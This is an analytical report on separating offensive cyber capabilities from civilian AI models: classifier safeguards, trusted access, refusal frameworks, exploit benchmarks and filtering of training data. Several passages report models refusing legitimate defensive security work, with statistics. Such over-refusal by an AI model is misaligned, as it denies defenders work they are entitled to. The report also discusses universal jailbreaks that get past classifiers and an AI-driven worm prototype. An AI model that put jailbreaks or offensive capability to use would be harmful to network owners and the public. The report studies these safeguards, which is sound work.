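# Whether offensive cyber capabilities can be separated from civilian AI models, and how military variants differ

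## The question, and the background it needs

On June 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released one AI model as two products. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run critical infrastructure, through a programme called Project Glasswing and in collaboration with the US government. The two products have the same price and differ mainly in their safeguards. On Fable 5, separate AI systems detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and pass them to an older, weaker model. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards on Mythos 5.

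Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on November 9, again presents the two as one model. Mythos 5.2 lacks the cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available only to authorised organisations, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026). Outside the subjects those safeguards cover, the two perform almost identically. On a test of scientific research work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

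The public product therefore still contains the ability to attack computer systems, behind a barrier. Whether that counts as separation depends on its purpose. A barrier may be enough to stop a teenager with a subscription, but someone worried about a foreign intelligence service stealing the model will want the ability to be absent. The same question arises when armed forces ask for models that refuse less than the civilian ones. A civilian model here means one that a developer offers to the public or to ordinary businesses with its standard safeguards. A military variant is a version that armed forces or intelligence services receive or build for themselves, with different safeguards, training or terms of use. Mythos 5 doesn't fit neatly into either category. Anthropic launched it for defenders, many of them private, but parts of the US National Security Agency (NSA) were also using it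 until the White House imposed limits in June, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*.

### Models, agents and refusals

A language model is a program that learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text and computer code, which enables it to answer questions and write prose and software. Its learning is stored as weights, many billions of numbers that are adjusted during training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and customers send requests there. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Safeguards that a developer runs alongside a closed model on its servers do not apply to a copy of the weights run elsewhere.

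An AI agent is a model connected to tools and running in a loop. It issues a command, reads the result, decides on the next step and carries on, sometimes for days. This matters for hacking because an intrusion is a long chain of small tasks. Anthropic said at the June launch that models of this class can find and exploit flaws and also handle other parts of an attack, such as scouting a target and moving between machines inside a network.

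A refusal is an answer in which the model declines the task. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and this behavior is stored in the weights. Many developers also add classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems that judge whether a request or an answer is allowed. Here, "safety filter" refers to both trained refusals and classifiers. A user may not be able to tell which one stopped a request, and on Fable 5 the user may see no refusal, only a notice that the weaker model is answering.

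### Worms, denial of service, exploits

Malware is software written to act against the owner of the machine it runs on. A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help. Denial of service means making a system unusable, commonly by flooding it with traffic. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to do something the owner did not authorise, such as take control of the machine.

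In a later post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity work into four categories. Worms and denial of service are "prohibited use" because attackers gain far more from them than defenders do. Writing exploits is one category lower, in "high-risk dual use", because professional testers do it every day to find out whether a client's systems would withstand a real intruder. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block both categories. The other two are a low-risk category, which includes finding flaws that other tools already find, and a benign one, which includes fixing known flaws and investigating a break-in.

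Dual-use here means useful for both attacking and defending computer systems. Anthropic applies the term to all security capabilities, even the prohibited ones, and its competitors broadly agree. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several large AI developers founded, calls the use of language models in cybersecurity inherently dual use. An attacker can use the same skill to find a weakness that a defender uses to find and patch it first, and often the only differences are who uses the skill and when.

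### What armed forces do in cyberspace

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) divides US military activity in cyberspace into three kinds. Offensive operations project power by applying force through networks. Defensive operations protect military and friendly systems. The third kind is building and running the military's own networks. Espionage takes place alongside these operations. The NSA, whose missions include signals intelligence, shares a base with US Cyber Command, and one officer heads both.

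The use of AI agents is easiest to see in defence. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reported in October that a US Army task force had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of AI agents. These teams guard military networks. Lt. Gen. Charles Moore, a former deputy commander of Cyber Command, expects the same tools to become essential for both offence and defence, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top secret networks*.

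Governments publish much less about offence, but the British account is unusually direct. The National Cyber Force's *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) describes covert operations that make an adversary's technology work badly or stop working, and that cut off communications at critical moments. The force, which combines military and intelligence staff, keeps destructive operations as an option but says it often achieves more by degrading a system over a period than by shutting it down, since an adversary can sometimes replace a dead system quickly. US doctrine is similar. An attack is meant to "degrade, disrupt, or destroy" a target's operation or availability, to a specified level and for a specified time, according to doctrine quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Offensive Cyber Operations in US Military Doctrine*. *Understanding and countering cyber threats*, from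 the Washington think tank Defense Priorities, argues that such operations have worked better for espionage and disruption than as a decisive element of war.

An offensive unit needs a way into its target, usually an exploit or stolen credentials. It then has to stay there, avoid detection and either take data out or make something fail. Anthropic lists gaining access and persisting under high-risk dual use, and evading defences, removing stolen data, malware and denial of service under prohibited use. A unit using Fable 5 for such a mission would therefore encounter the filter at every stage, while most of the daily work of a unit that patches servers and reads logs would fall in the benign category.

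The military's own division between offence and defence does not quite match the line between what a civilian model should provide and what it should withhold. The Congressional Research Service describes a US strategy of "defending forward", in which the military disrupts hostile activity at its source, and this can involve acting against an adversary's network. An order with a defensive purpose may therefore call for tools that a civilian model should withhold.

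### Four places to draw the line

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI systems are, with some exceptions, neutral between offence and defence, and that which side they favour depends on how people develop, deploy and control them. Four of their six factors are a system's raw capability, its safeguards, who can access it, and its social and legal setting. These correspond closely to the places where someone could try to separate offensive cyber ability from civilian AI. The other two, how easily others can modify a system and how it spreads, affect whether a separation lasts.

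The most thorough way to separate offensive capabilities from a civilian model would be to change what the model learns. If it had never learned to write exploits, or had truly lost that skill, no prompt could elicit it and a thief could not get it by stealing the weights. Anthropic did not take this approach with Fable 5. The dual-use argument suggests it would be hard, because a model that can find and repair a subtle flaw already has much of the skill needed to exploit one. Exploiting the flaw still takes some additional skill, though, and running a whole intrusion takes more.

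Filters leave the ability in the model and are meant to block its use, so the separation is a matter of degree. In Anthropic's own tests, which included no attempts at evasion, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks. But the company concedes that it is "likely impossible" to rule out every universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the filter for a whole class of harmful tasks. The separation can no longer be relied on once someone else has the weights, because they don't have to run the classifiers.

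A third place to draw the separation is the list of permitted users. Anthropic observes that an authorised test and a crime can involve the same actions and differ only in who is doing the work and under what authority. A filter cannot reliably determine either from the text of a request alone. Trusted access therefore gives verified users a model with fewer cyber restrictions. *Real-time cyber safeguards*, published by Anthropic, sets out three tiers of this access as of October 2026. Trusted access separates people, and it is only as reliable as the vetting and the security of the accounts.

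Rules and contracts also divide civilian from military supply. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to create malware or develop tools for denial-of-service attacks, with an exception for authorised security work, and it allows the company to write different restrictions into contracts with certain government customers. Such restrictions can be set and changed quickly. When parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 in June, a political decision was enough, and the model did not have to change. But a contract does nothing to stop a person who never signed it.

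The learned ability to carry out cyber attacks may therefore be inseparable from a civilian model. Filters may mostly separate offensive from civilian use while the developer runs the model, access controls may do so between known customers, and law and contract may do so on paper. These are starting guesses, and the evidence on each is uneven. Current practice is fairly clear, however. Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index*, a ranking of models by a US defence contractor with an interest in the subject, found in October 2026 that every leading US provider it tested restricts autonomous attacks through refusals, screening or special access. None of these measures removes the learned ability. The index adds that models which refuse to carry out an attack may still be good at finding vulnerabilities.

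### Where people disagree

Anthropic is the clearest defender of layered safeguards. It combines classifiers with refusal training, access controls and after-the-fact monitoring. It does not promise to stop every jailbreak, but it aims to make any that remain slow and difficult enough for the company to catch them before anyone uses them at scale. This standard is reasonable, though much lower than strict separation. The early evidence was encouraging but limited. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, while the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief initial testing period.

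Many professional network defenders think refusals hinder them more than attackers. The technology services firm WWT argues in *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* that blanket refusals do little to stop determined attackers but reliably obstruct defenders, though it grants that the danger of a capable model without refusals justifies having them. Cisco Talos, the security research arm of a network equipment company, titled its article *The safety penalty* after the burden it sees on defenders. Both firms sell security products or services, so their claims warrant some caution. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, gave a more concrete example. He told CSO, a trade publication, that in his first trials Fable 5 handed routine incident response and basic forensic work to the weaker model. Anthropic's later list classes incident response as benign and treats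 blocks there as probable errors caused by a deliberately wide safety margin. The company's reassurance that fallbacks occur in fewer than 5% of sessions does not really answer Lee, because the figure covers all users, most of whom never ask about security, and the rate among defenders could still be very high.

The other dispute is over who should set the limits on military use. One view is that states should. *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (Axios, 2026) reports the position of Cyber Command's first AI officer that existing military rules already govern the risk of hitting civilian infrastructure and that AI needs no special policy for it. This view has a serious democratic argument behind it, because Congress has affirmed that the military may conduct offensive cyber operations at the President's direction, subject to the law of armed conflict, while voters did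 not choose any software company's terms of service. The view is also compatible with strict filters on civilian products. Stassis (2026), in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called the weaponisation of models concerning and said that companies have a responsibility to safeguard them. The argument leaves the question of reliability open, since targeting rules bind commanders but do not ensure that an AI agent will behave as its commander expects.

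Others hold that developers should keep some limits of their own, whoever the customer is. Anthropic's policy allows looser terms for a government only if the safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment". The company's limits have led to a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, though not over offensive hacking. According to the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because of its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A developer's leverage also depends on having something the customer cannot get elsewhere. Cyber Command's AI officer stressed the ability to switch between models, including ones from outside the United States. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic estimated that tools comparable to its first Mythos model could be widely available within six to 24 months.

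## Where offensive code begins: worms, denial-of-service tools and exploits

To keep offensive requests away from a civilian model, a developer needs a rule for recognising them from text typed by a stranger. The developer could judge a request by the user's intent, by its technical content (what the requested code would do), or by authorisation (whether someone with authority over the target system has agreed). A worm written to extort money from hospitals fails all three tests, but plenty of ordinary security work passes one and fails another.

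### Judging by intent

Most people call code malicious because of the intent behind it. A student studying how a worm spreads inside a sealed laboratory may write much the same program as a criminal who wants to release one. But a model's only information about a user's purpose is what the user chooses to tell it.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) show in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that the wording around a request can decide whether a model refuses it. They gave models login details for a company's cloud storage and asked them to find files whose names suggested passwords, download them and delete the last day's activity logs. Three frontier models refused the request with one preamble and complied with another, although the requested actions were identical. Three frontier models also refused to help harvest posts from websites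 that block automated visitors, which is surely less serious than stealing passwords and deleting the logs. A few prompts can't show how often such reversals happen.

Most of the team worked at Irregular, an AI security company. Irregular's earlier article, *Navigating Dual-Use*, notes that a user can change the stated purpose of a request by adding a phrase about testing their own system. It also acknowledges that any refusal policy will block some legitimate work and allow some harmful work.

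A stated bad purpose still deserves attention, because few honest users will invent one. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), on the company's trusted access scheme, bars "any request with stated malicious intent" at every level of access. This rule hardly hinders defenders, and it catches careless criminals. An innocent explanation should count for much less, since anyone can write one.

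When a user's intent is unclear, a model may refuse a request because of the words in it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every prompt had a legitimate purpose. The models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the rest. They refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems harder to break into and none of the requests about reading logs. The models all date from 2024 and newer ones may do better, but defenders will always have to name the threats they are defending against.

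A developer's good intent also does not constrain others who copy the code. For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a working AI-driven worm on an isolated network to find out whether the threat was real. Their research was acceptable by the test of intent, but they still treated the worm as dangerous. They left out features that would help the worm hide, withheld details from the paper and kept the code to themselves while their university set up a process for vetting other researchers.

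### Judging by content

A developer can instead consider what the requested code would do, regardless of who wants it. For denial of service, this solves only part of the problem. A load-testing tool sends a website many artificial visits so that its owner can see how much traffic it can carry, while a traffic flood does the same thing to keep real visitors from getting through. The same program may serve both purposes, depending on whose server it targets, and inspecting the code won't always reveal whose server that is.

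Code for commanding hijacked computers, unlike a traffic generator, does reveal its purpose. A large flood often comes from thousands of computers that an attacker has taken over and directs together. Someone testing their own website can rent the computers they need, so code for directing stolen ones has little use in an honest test. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 roughly follow this distinction. They prohibit denial of service and the channels attackers use to control compromised machines, and they don't mention load testing. If a request for a traffic generator names no target, the classifier has too little information to tell whether it is for a test or an attack.

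Worms raise the opposite problem, because a worm can do something useful on the machines it infects. In August 2003 a worm called Blaster infected more than 100,000 Windows machines in its first week. Welchia, also known as Nachi, appeared a week after Blaster and got in through the same flaw. It then deleted Blaster, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch for the flaw, and restarted the machine. People at first took Welchia for a good worm, according to Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms*.

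Welchia caused trouble through the traffic it generated. It searched constantly for new machines, and many infected computers on one network might try to download the patch at once. In InternetNews's *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*, a manager at the security company Symantec said the worm was denying service to critical servers and keeping administrators from cleaning up after Blaster. It brought web services on 50,000 US Navy computers to a near standstill, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003), and a Navy officer described the effect as a sort of inadvertent denial-of-service attack. The following month, according to InternetNews's *Welchia Hits State Department Computers*, the State Department confirmed that Welchia had crippled its system for screening visa applicants, though the outage lasted only a few hours.

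Welchia counts as defensive by its apparent intent but not by its content, and content is the better test here because much of the harm came from the spreading itself. The worm also acted without authorisation. The Navy already had Microsoft's patch but was testing it first because earlier patches had caused problems. With hindsight the officer wished the Navy had moved faster, but the decision was the Navy's to make, and the worm pre-empted it. Weaver (2003), a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote on a security mailing list that the Navy outage should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

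The idea still has some support. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their prototype to find and patch vulnerable machines before an attacker reaches them. An organisation could consent to this on its own network, but the program would have little reason to spread by itself, since administrators can already send out patches from a central server. Self-spreading is much more useful to an attacker. Guan and colleagues note that WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, and that NotPetya caused over $10 billion in damage later that year.

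Exploits are harder to place than worms or floods because small changes can turn a harmless demonstration into an attack. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) separates three kinds of work and illustrates each with the same flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. A security analysis explains that one PHP function handles errors badly and can write data outside the memory set aside for it. A proof of concept supplies an input that makes PHP crash under a tool that watches for memory errors. This shows that the flaw is real and an input can reach it, but gives an attacker no useful control. An exploit for the same flaw gave its user a remote command session on the server.

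This proof of concept is far from a working exploit, but others need almost no change. If a flaw lets a stranger run commands on a server, the simplest proof is to run a harmless command, and an attacker then needs only to substitute a harmful one. Saebo and colleagues tested how much a proof of concept helps by asking two open-weight models to write exploits with and without one. Their Task Weaponization Score is an expert rating of how little work remains to turn a proof of concept into an attack. On the 27 flaws whose proofs of concept ranked highest, one model succeeded on 15 without the proof of concept and 26 with it, and the other's successes rose from 21 to 26.

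Allowing every proof of concept would therefore give users some attacks that are almost complete, but blocking them all would hurt software maintainers, who often need to trigger a flaw to confirm that a patch has fixed it. Saebo and colleagues note that public collections of such code use "proof of concept" and "exploit" inconsistently, so a rule can't depend on which term a request uses.

### Judging by authorisation

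A load test is legitimate when the server's owner permits it, since owners may flood their own servers. Most penetration testing is legitimate for the same reason, because a client hires professionals to try to break into its systems. When Anthropic (2025) announced changes to its usage policy, it continued to support work that strengthens cybersecurity, such as finding vulnerabilities with the system owner's consent.

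Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, state that AI agents cannot reliably verify authorisation. They propose sorting requests by target. An agent would always refuse to test government, healthcare, power-grid and transport systems, and always agree to attack practice targets built for the purpose. For everything else, which they say covers most security work, the answer would depend on context. They also want an agent to examine a target before deciding, because a web address alone can mislead it into refusing a harmless test or agreeing to a real attack. This would help the agent identify the target, but not establish whether the owner has agreed to the test.

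Claiming authorisation can make a model more likely to refuse a request. Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying the user was on the defending team, against 11.6% of prompts that did not. When the researchers reworded refused prompts to remove the claim, the refusal rate for that set of tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of the fall may be chance, since a model can answer the same prompt differently on a second attempt. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to associate such claims with attempts to trick them. If so, the suspicion was reasonable, because attackers make the same claims, but it also led models to refuse honest users for explaining their role. Distinguishing the two groups takes better proof of authorisation, which has to come from outside the conversation.

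Even verified permission does not settle every case. Writing code does not touch anyone's system, so a researcher who wants a proof of concept for widely used software may have no particular owner to ask. Owners can also give consent only for their own machines, but a worm released with permission inside one company may spread outside it, and a heavy load test may slow down other customers of the same hosting firm.

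### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic combines content and authorisation in the four categories it published for Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. The categories describe what the classifiers are supposed to do, and the company expects them to change.

Besides worms and denial-of-service floods, prohibited use includes ransomware, programs that wipe data, sabotage of physical systems such as power and water, attacks on the internet's routing and naming systems, and all development of malware, including fixing bugs in it. Anthropic lists self-spreading mechanisms separately from worms, under malware delivery, which would presumably cover a program that spread to install patches, as Welchia did.

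High-risk dual use covers exploit development, penetration testing, gaining more privileges once inside a system, and security assessments of industrial, telecommunications and financial infrastructure. Whether such work is legitimate depends only on who the user is and what they are authorised to do, which a classifier cannot check. Anthropic therefore planned to block this work on Fable 5 until it had better controls for limiting access to "known good actors".

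Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems and testing encryption protocols for research, tend to be defensive. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but says it still blocks a large fraction so that fewer high-risk requests slip through. Benign uses include writing secure code, installing patches, teaching, and taking malware apart to see how it works. A defender may therefore ask Fable 5 to explain a piece of malware but not to repair it, which is a sensible boundary.

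A classifier can block a user who has broken no rule. Anthropic's usage policy states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. A hired tester who asks Fable 5 for an exploit, for example, may be blocked even with a signed contract.

The case for the prohibited category is that attackers gain far more from it than defenders do. This argument is strong for worms, as Welchia and the ease of central patching suggest. It is also fairly strong for denial of service, because website owners can check capacity with an ordinary load test. It is weakest for evading security software and removing data, which Anthropic admits that defenders do regularly. A company has to let someone try to evade its security software to find out whether it works. Anthropic bans these techniques anyway because the potential harm is high and they turn up often in real attacks. That is a defensible reason, but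 it means the imbalance between attackers and defenders doesn't justify the whole category.

The boundary between high-risk and low-risk requests also changes over time. Anthropic wants to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find, and to allow the discovery of flaws that they can. The same request may therefore become low-risk when a competitor releases a better model. Irregular similarly suggests that a reasonable policy might prohibit writing an exploit for a newly published flaw but allow one for an older flaw that most systems should already have patched.

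### Five dimensions instead of four boxes

Linder and colleagues rate each request on five scales instead of sorting requests into categories, and they ignore what the user says about their purpose. Two scales estimate the potential harm and two estimate the value to defenders. The fifth, technical complexity, affects both, because an expert-level answer gives more help to a novice, whether attacker or defender. Security experts developed the scales by writing sample requests and looking for pairs that had the same ratings but seemed to deserve different treatment.

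The table applies both schemes to two of their examples. One asks the model to scan a private codebase for common security flaws, and the other asks it to connect to a remote Windows machine and encrypt its system files. Asterisks mark ratings inferred from the published definitions, and the other ratings come from Linder and colleagues.

| What the scheme rates | Codebase scan | Remote encryption |
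|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution: how much of an attack the answer carries out, from none to nearly all | Minimal | Meaningful* |
| Offensive risk: the expected harm if the user is hostile, from negligible to catastrophic | Low* | Medium* |
| Technical complexity: the skill shown in the answer, from non-expert to expert | Apprentice* | Apprentice* |
| Defensive benefit: how far the answer could improve security, from negligible to essential | Significant* | Negligible |
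| Expected frequency for legitimate users, from extremely rare to extremely common | Quite common (for a version that also asks for fixes) | Extremely rare, or no legitimate use |
| Anthropic's category for Fable 5 | Low-risk dual use* | Prohibited use* |

Both schemes favour the scan and reject the encryption request, but for different reasons. Anthropic's categories forbid the encryption request because it sabotages data. On the five scales, the strongest reason to reject it is that defenders almost never need what it asks for. Its potential harm is not extreme, because it damages one machine that the owner could probably rebuild. The strictest sample policy in the paper allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. The encryption request fails that policy, while the scan passes on the ratings above. Fable 5's classifiers might still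 block the scan, since they stop so much low-risk work.

The scales are most useful for requests that change by degrees. Linder and colleagues start with a request to check a codebase for syntax errors, which contributes nothing to an attack. A request about common security flaws contributes a little. If the user also wants an exploit for whatever the model finds, the model does the main technical work of an attack. If it must then find vulnerable targets and run the exploit against them, it does nearly all the work. These steps resemble the path from analysis to exploit that Saebo and colleagues describe. Under Anthropic's categories, the first request would probably be benign, the second low-risk, and the last two high-risk.

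The scales can also distinguish requests that standard catalogues of attack techniques treat alike. In one of the paper's comparisons, one user asks how to make software start automatically when someone logs into Windows, and another asks how to make it start when a piece of network equipment boots. Three established frameworks classify the two requests identically. Linder and colleagues rate the Windows request as low risk and quite common among legitimate users. They rate the network equipment request as medium risk and quite uncommon, because such equipment has weaker intrusion detection and the task takes much more expertise.

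The scheme has problems, most of them acknowledged in the paper. The ratings are expert judgements, and experts disagreed even on how much skill one standard extraction task requires. They disagree more about how often defenders make a given request, which Linder and colleagues think a developer should measure from real traffic. The paper also offers no way to rate requests automatically, which any deployed filter would need. Each request gets its own rating, so an attacker who splits a task into small requests may escape notice. The scales also do not distinguish explaining how to do something from doing it, a large difference once a model can act as an agent.

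The scheme also takes some account of intent. Linder and colleagues treat a request that legitimate users rarely make as a weak sign of bad intent, but warn that rare administrative tasks are often innocent. Each organisation still has to decide how much risk to accept when choosing among the paper's three sample policies, which handle some requests differently.

### When the user is a state

In its asymmetry argument, Anthropic assumes that attackers are the people to stop. But a military unit with lawful orders to disrupt an enemy's network is also technically an attacker. Neither Anthropic nor Linder and colleagues analyze that case, so the following is this report's own analysis, based on what they published.

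Such a unit has reason to want a tool that helps attackers more than defenders. Britain's National Cyber Force, for instance, cuts off adversaries' communications, and denial of service is one way to do that. A model sold to everyone should refuse to help with tools this useful to attackers, because the developer can't tell the unit from a criminal, and helping both would do the public little good. The argument for refusing is much weaker once the developer knows who the customer is.

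The argument from severity is stronger, though not equally for every tool. A flood aimed at one server mostly affects that server and whatever depends on it, and the attacker can stop sending traffic. A worm keeps spreading without its author. The US and British governments blamed NotPetya on the Russian military, and its damage reached companies around the world. Welchia disabled much of a US Navy network, although it was apparently built to help. A state therefore has a much better claim to denial-of-service tools than to worms. Guan and colleagues mention a possible exception, in which a state that cares about precision could in principle combine an AI-driven worm with a way of choosing targets to gain lasting access to selected systems. They didn't test this, and a worm that picks the wrong machine could also breach the law of armed conflict.

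Anthropic's verification programme accepts government teams that test systems by attacking them, but they must confirm that someone with authority over the systems has approved each test in advance. A military unit attacking an enemy's network cannot meet this condition, because its authority comes from its own government and not from the network's owner. The programme also bars denial-of-service attacks at every level of access, though its published list of such bans does not name worms. An October 2026 version of the programme's page describes it as "built for defense" and takes a more cautious approach to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass capabilities on or repurpose them.

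Jones and colleagues' target list has the same problem. Their agent would always refuse to attack government, power and transport systems, to protect the public from serious harm, but a military planner might want to disrupt some of those systems. So a military variant used for offence would need different rules about permission and targets, and extending a defender's access would not be enough.

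The five scales might be easier to adapt. A developer could replace defensive benefit with value to an authorised mission and keep offensive risk unchanged, since that scale already covers how far the harm could spread and whether it could be undone, which a responsible commander would want to know. But the state requesting the tool would also judge the mission's value, and a model can't verify that a target is lawful any better than it can verify that a penetration tester has a contract.

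## Whether offensive skill can be left out of a civilian model

The usual argument against building a model that never learns to write worms or exploits is that removing the offensive ability would damage the civilian product, because finding and exploiting flaws draws on the same skills that civilian users need for writing and debugging code.

The conclusion follows only if offence needs nothing beyond the shared skills. If writing an exploit also takes knowledge or practice that ordinary programming doesn't, a developer could withhold that knowledge or practice and keep the shared skills.

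### How much attack and repair have in common

The overlap between offensive skill and ordinary programming is clearest in the search for flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, finds them. The model reads a program's source code, picks out possible flaws and runs the program to check, adding debugging output where that helps, just as a programmer does when chasing an ordinary bug. The oldest flaw it found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, in networking code that checked the end of a range of numbers but not the start. Repairing that code and attacking it both depend on seeing this mistake. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) draws the same connection, noting that models that are strong at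 coding may also be able to automate attack or defence.

Exploiting a flaw is harder than finding one. Carlini and colleagues describe a memory flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that they think would be hard to turn into a working exploit. Mythos Preview failed to produce an exploit for another flaw, in software that runs virtual machines. The gap between finding and exploiting flaws was much wider in Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, which wrote a working exploit for flaws it had found in the Firefox browser twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

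*ExploitBench* (2026) shows a similar split across companies. The benchmark divides exploitation into 16 measurable stages, from reaching the flawed code to running any code the attacker chooses. Eight publicly available models routinely reached the flaw and crashed the program but did not routinely reach the last stage. Mythos Preview reached that stage on 18 of 41 flaws.

So Opus 4.6 was a commercial coding model that could find and fix flaws but almost never exploit them unaided. This is evidence against the idea that offence requires no skill beyond finding and fixing flaws. The premise about civilian needs is also questionable, because nearly every programmer wants help with debugging, but complete exploits matter mainly to penetration testers. A maintainer checking a patch can often use a harmless crash instead. Leaving exploit skill out of a civilian model would disappoint some professionals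 but hardly affect anyone else.

But the gap closed within one generation of models. Whether a developer could have prevented this depends on why it happened.

### Where Mythos Preview's skill came from

Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model for these abilities. Carlini and colleagues write that the abilities "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and that the same improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes the training data too generally for outsiders to check this.

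*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post whose author had no inside information and called it "highly speculative", offers a rival explanation. The author suspects that Anthropic used reinforcement learning on cyberattacks, in which a model attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever worked. Hacking suits this method because checking whether an attack succeeded is much easier than carrying one out. The author also cites the test results, which show huge gains in cybersecurity, substantial gains in coding and smaller ones in most other areas.

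Anthropic knows how it trained the model, so its statement deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. But the statement could be true even if the model had a great deal of practice on coding tasks that resemble security work. Other companies' records don't settle the matter either. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, but OpenAI could have reached that level by either route.

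If exploit skill follows from general progress, every better coding model will have it unless the developer removes it. If it came from dedicated training, a developer could keep a civilian model weaker by skipping that training. But according to the blog post, coding skill also gave the model the start it needed, and others could train existing open-weight models to a similar level within a year. If so, an armed force could take a civilian model and add the missing skill itself.

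*Claude Opus 4.7*, Anthropic's announcement of a model released a week after Mythos Preview, says the company experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. Opus 4.7 was weaker in this area than Mythos Preview, but it was also less capable overall, so the experiment may not account for much of the difference.

### Facts and general skill

A developer could remove specific knowledge, general skill, or both from a model. Specific knowledge includes how a particular family of malware works, which tricks hide a program from security software, and how people have exploited published flaws. General skill means following what a program does, noticing where it goes wrong, and planning and testing a long series of steps. A civilian coding model can do without most of the specific knowledge, but customers pay for its general skill.

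Researchers have mostly measured knowledge. Their usual test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a 2024 set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its makers published it with an unlearning method, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026). Cybersecurity accounts for 1,987 of the questions, according to *ICCU* (2026), and random guessing scores 25%.

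Some of those questions are harmless. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) sampled 128 of the cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 tested no dangerous knowledge, including one that asks which command changes a file's permissions. The paper estimates that a model that had lost only its dangerous knowledge would still score about 30%, so a score close to 25% suggests that the model has also lost basic system administration knowledge. Since no question requires the model to write or run anything, a low score is weak evidence that an agent built on it couldn't attack a system.

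### Filtering the training data

Pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, teaches a model to predict text from an enormous collection. A developer can filter a subject out of that collection by building a small classifier to recognise it, discarding every document that scores above a threshold, and training the model from scratch on the rest. Researchers then test whether the removal lasts by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further) on the missing subject and measuring how quickly it catches up.

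In biology, filtering training data holds up well against hostile fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered the data for models with 6.9 billion weights and reported that the suppression withstood up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such fine-tuning. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered models were about as weak on medical text as unfiltered models trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The effect grew as the models got larger.

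Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative experiment for cybersecurity, reported in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, scientific papers and code. They also had about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, nuclear physics, cybersecurity and the programming language Lisp. They trained each filtered model on at most one of these four sets.

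Roland and colleagues express the results as a compute ratio. They measure how badly a filtered model predicts text on a subject, then work out what fraction of its own training an unfiltered model needs to do equally well. A ratio of 1 means filtering did not worsen predictions on that subject, and a lower ratio means it worsened them more. On the general material, which included ordinary code, the filtered models averaged 0.99.

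The filtering sacrificed little, but it removed only a limited kind of knowledge. The cybersecurity texts were research papers, so the filtered models missed what academics write about security, and nobody tested whether any of the models could exploit a flaw. The 0.99 figure is an average over web text, papers and code. It measures how well the models predict text, which is a useful guide to ability but does not establish that the filtered models can debug code as well as unfiltered ones.

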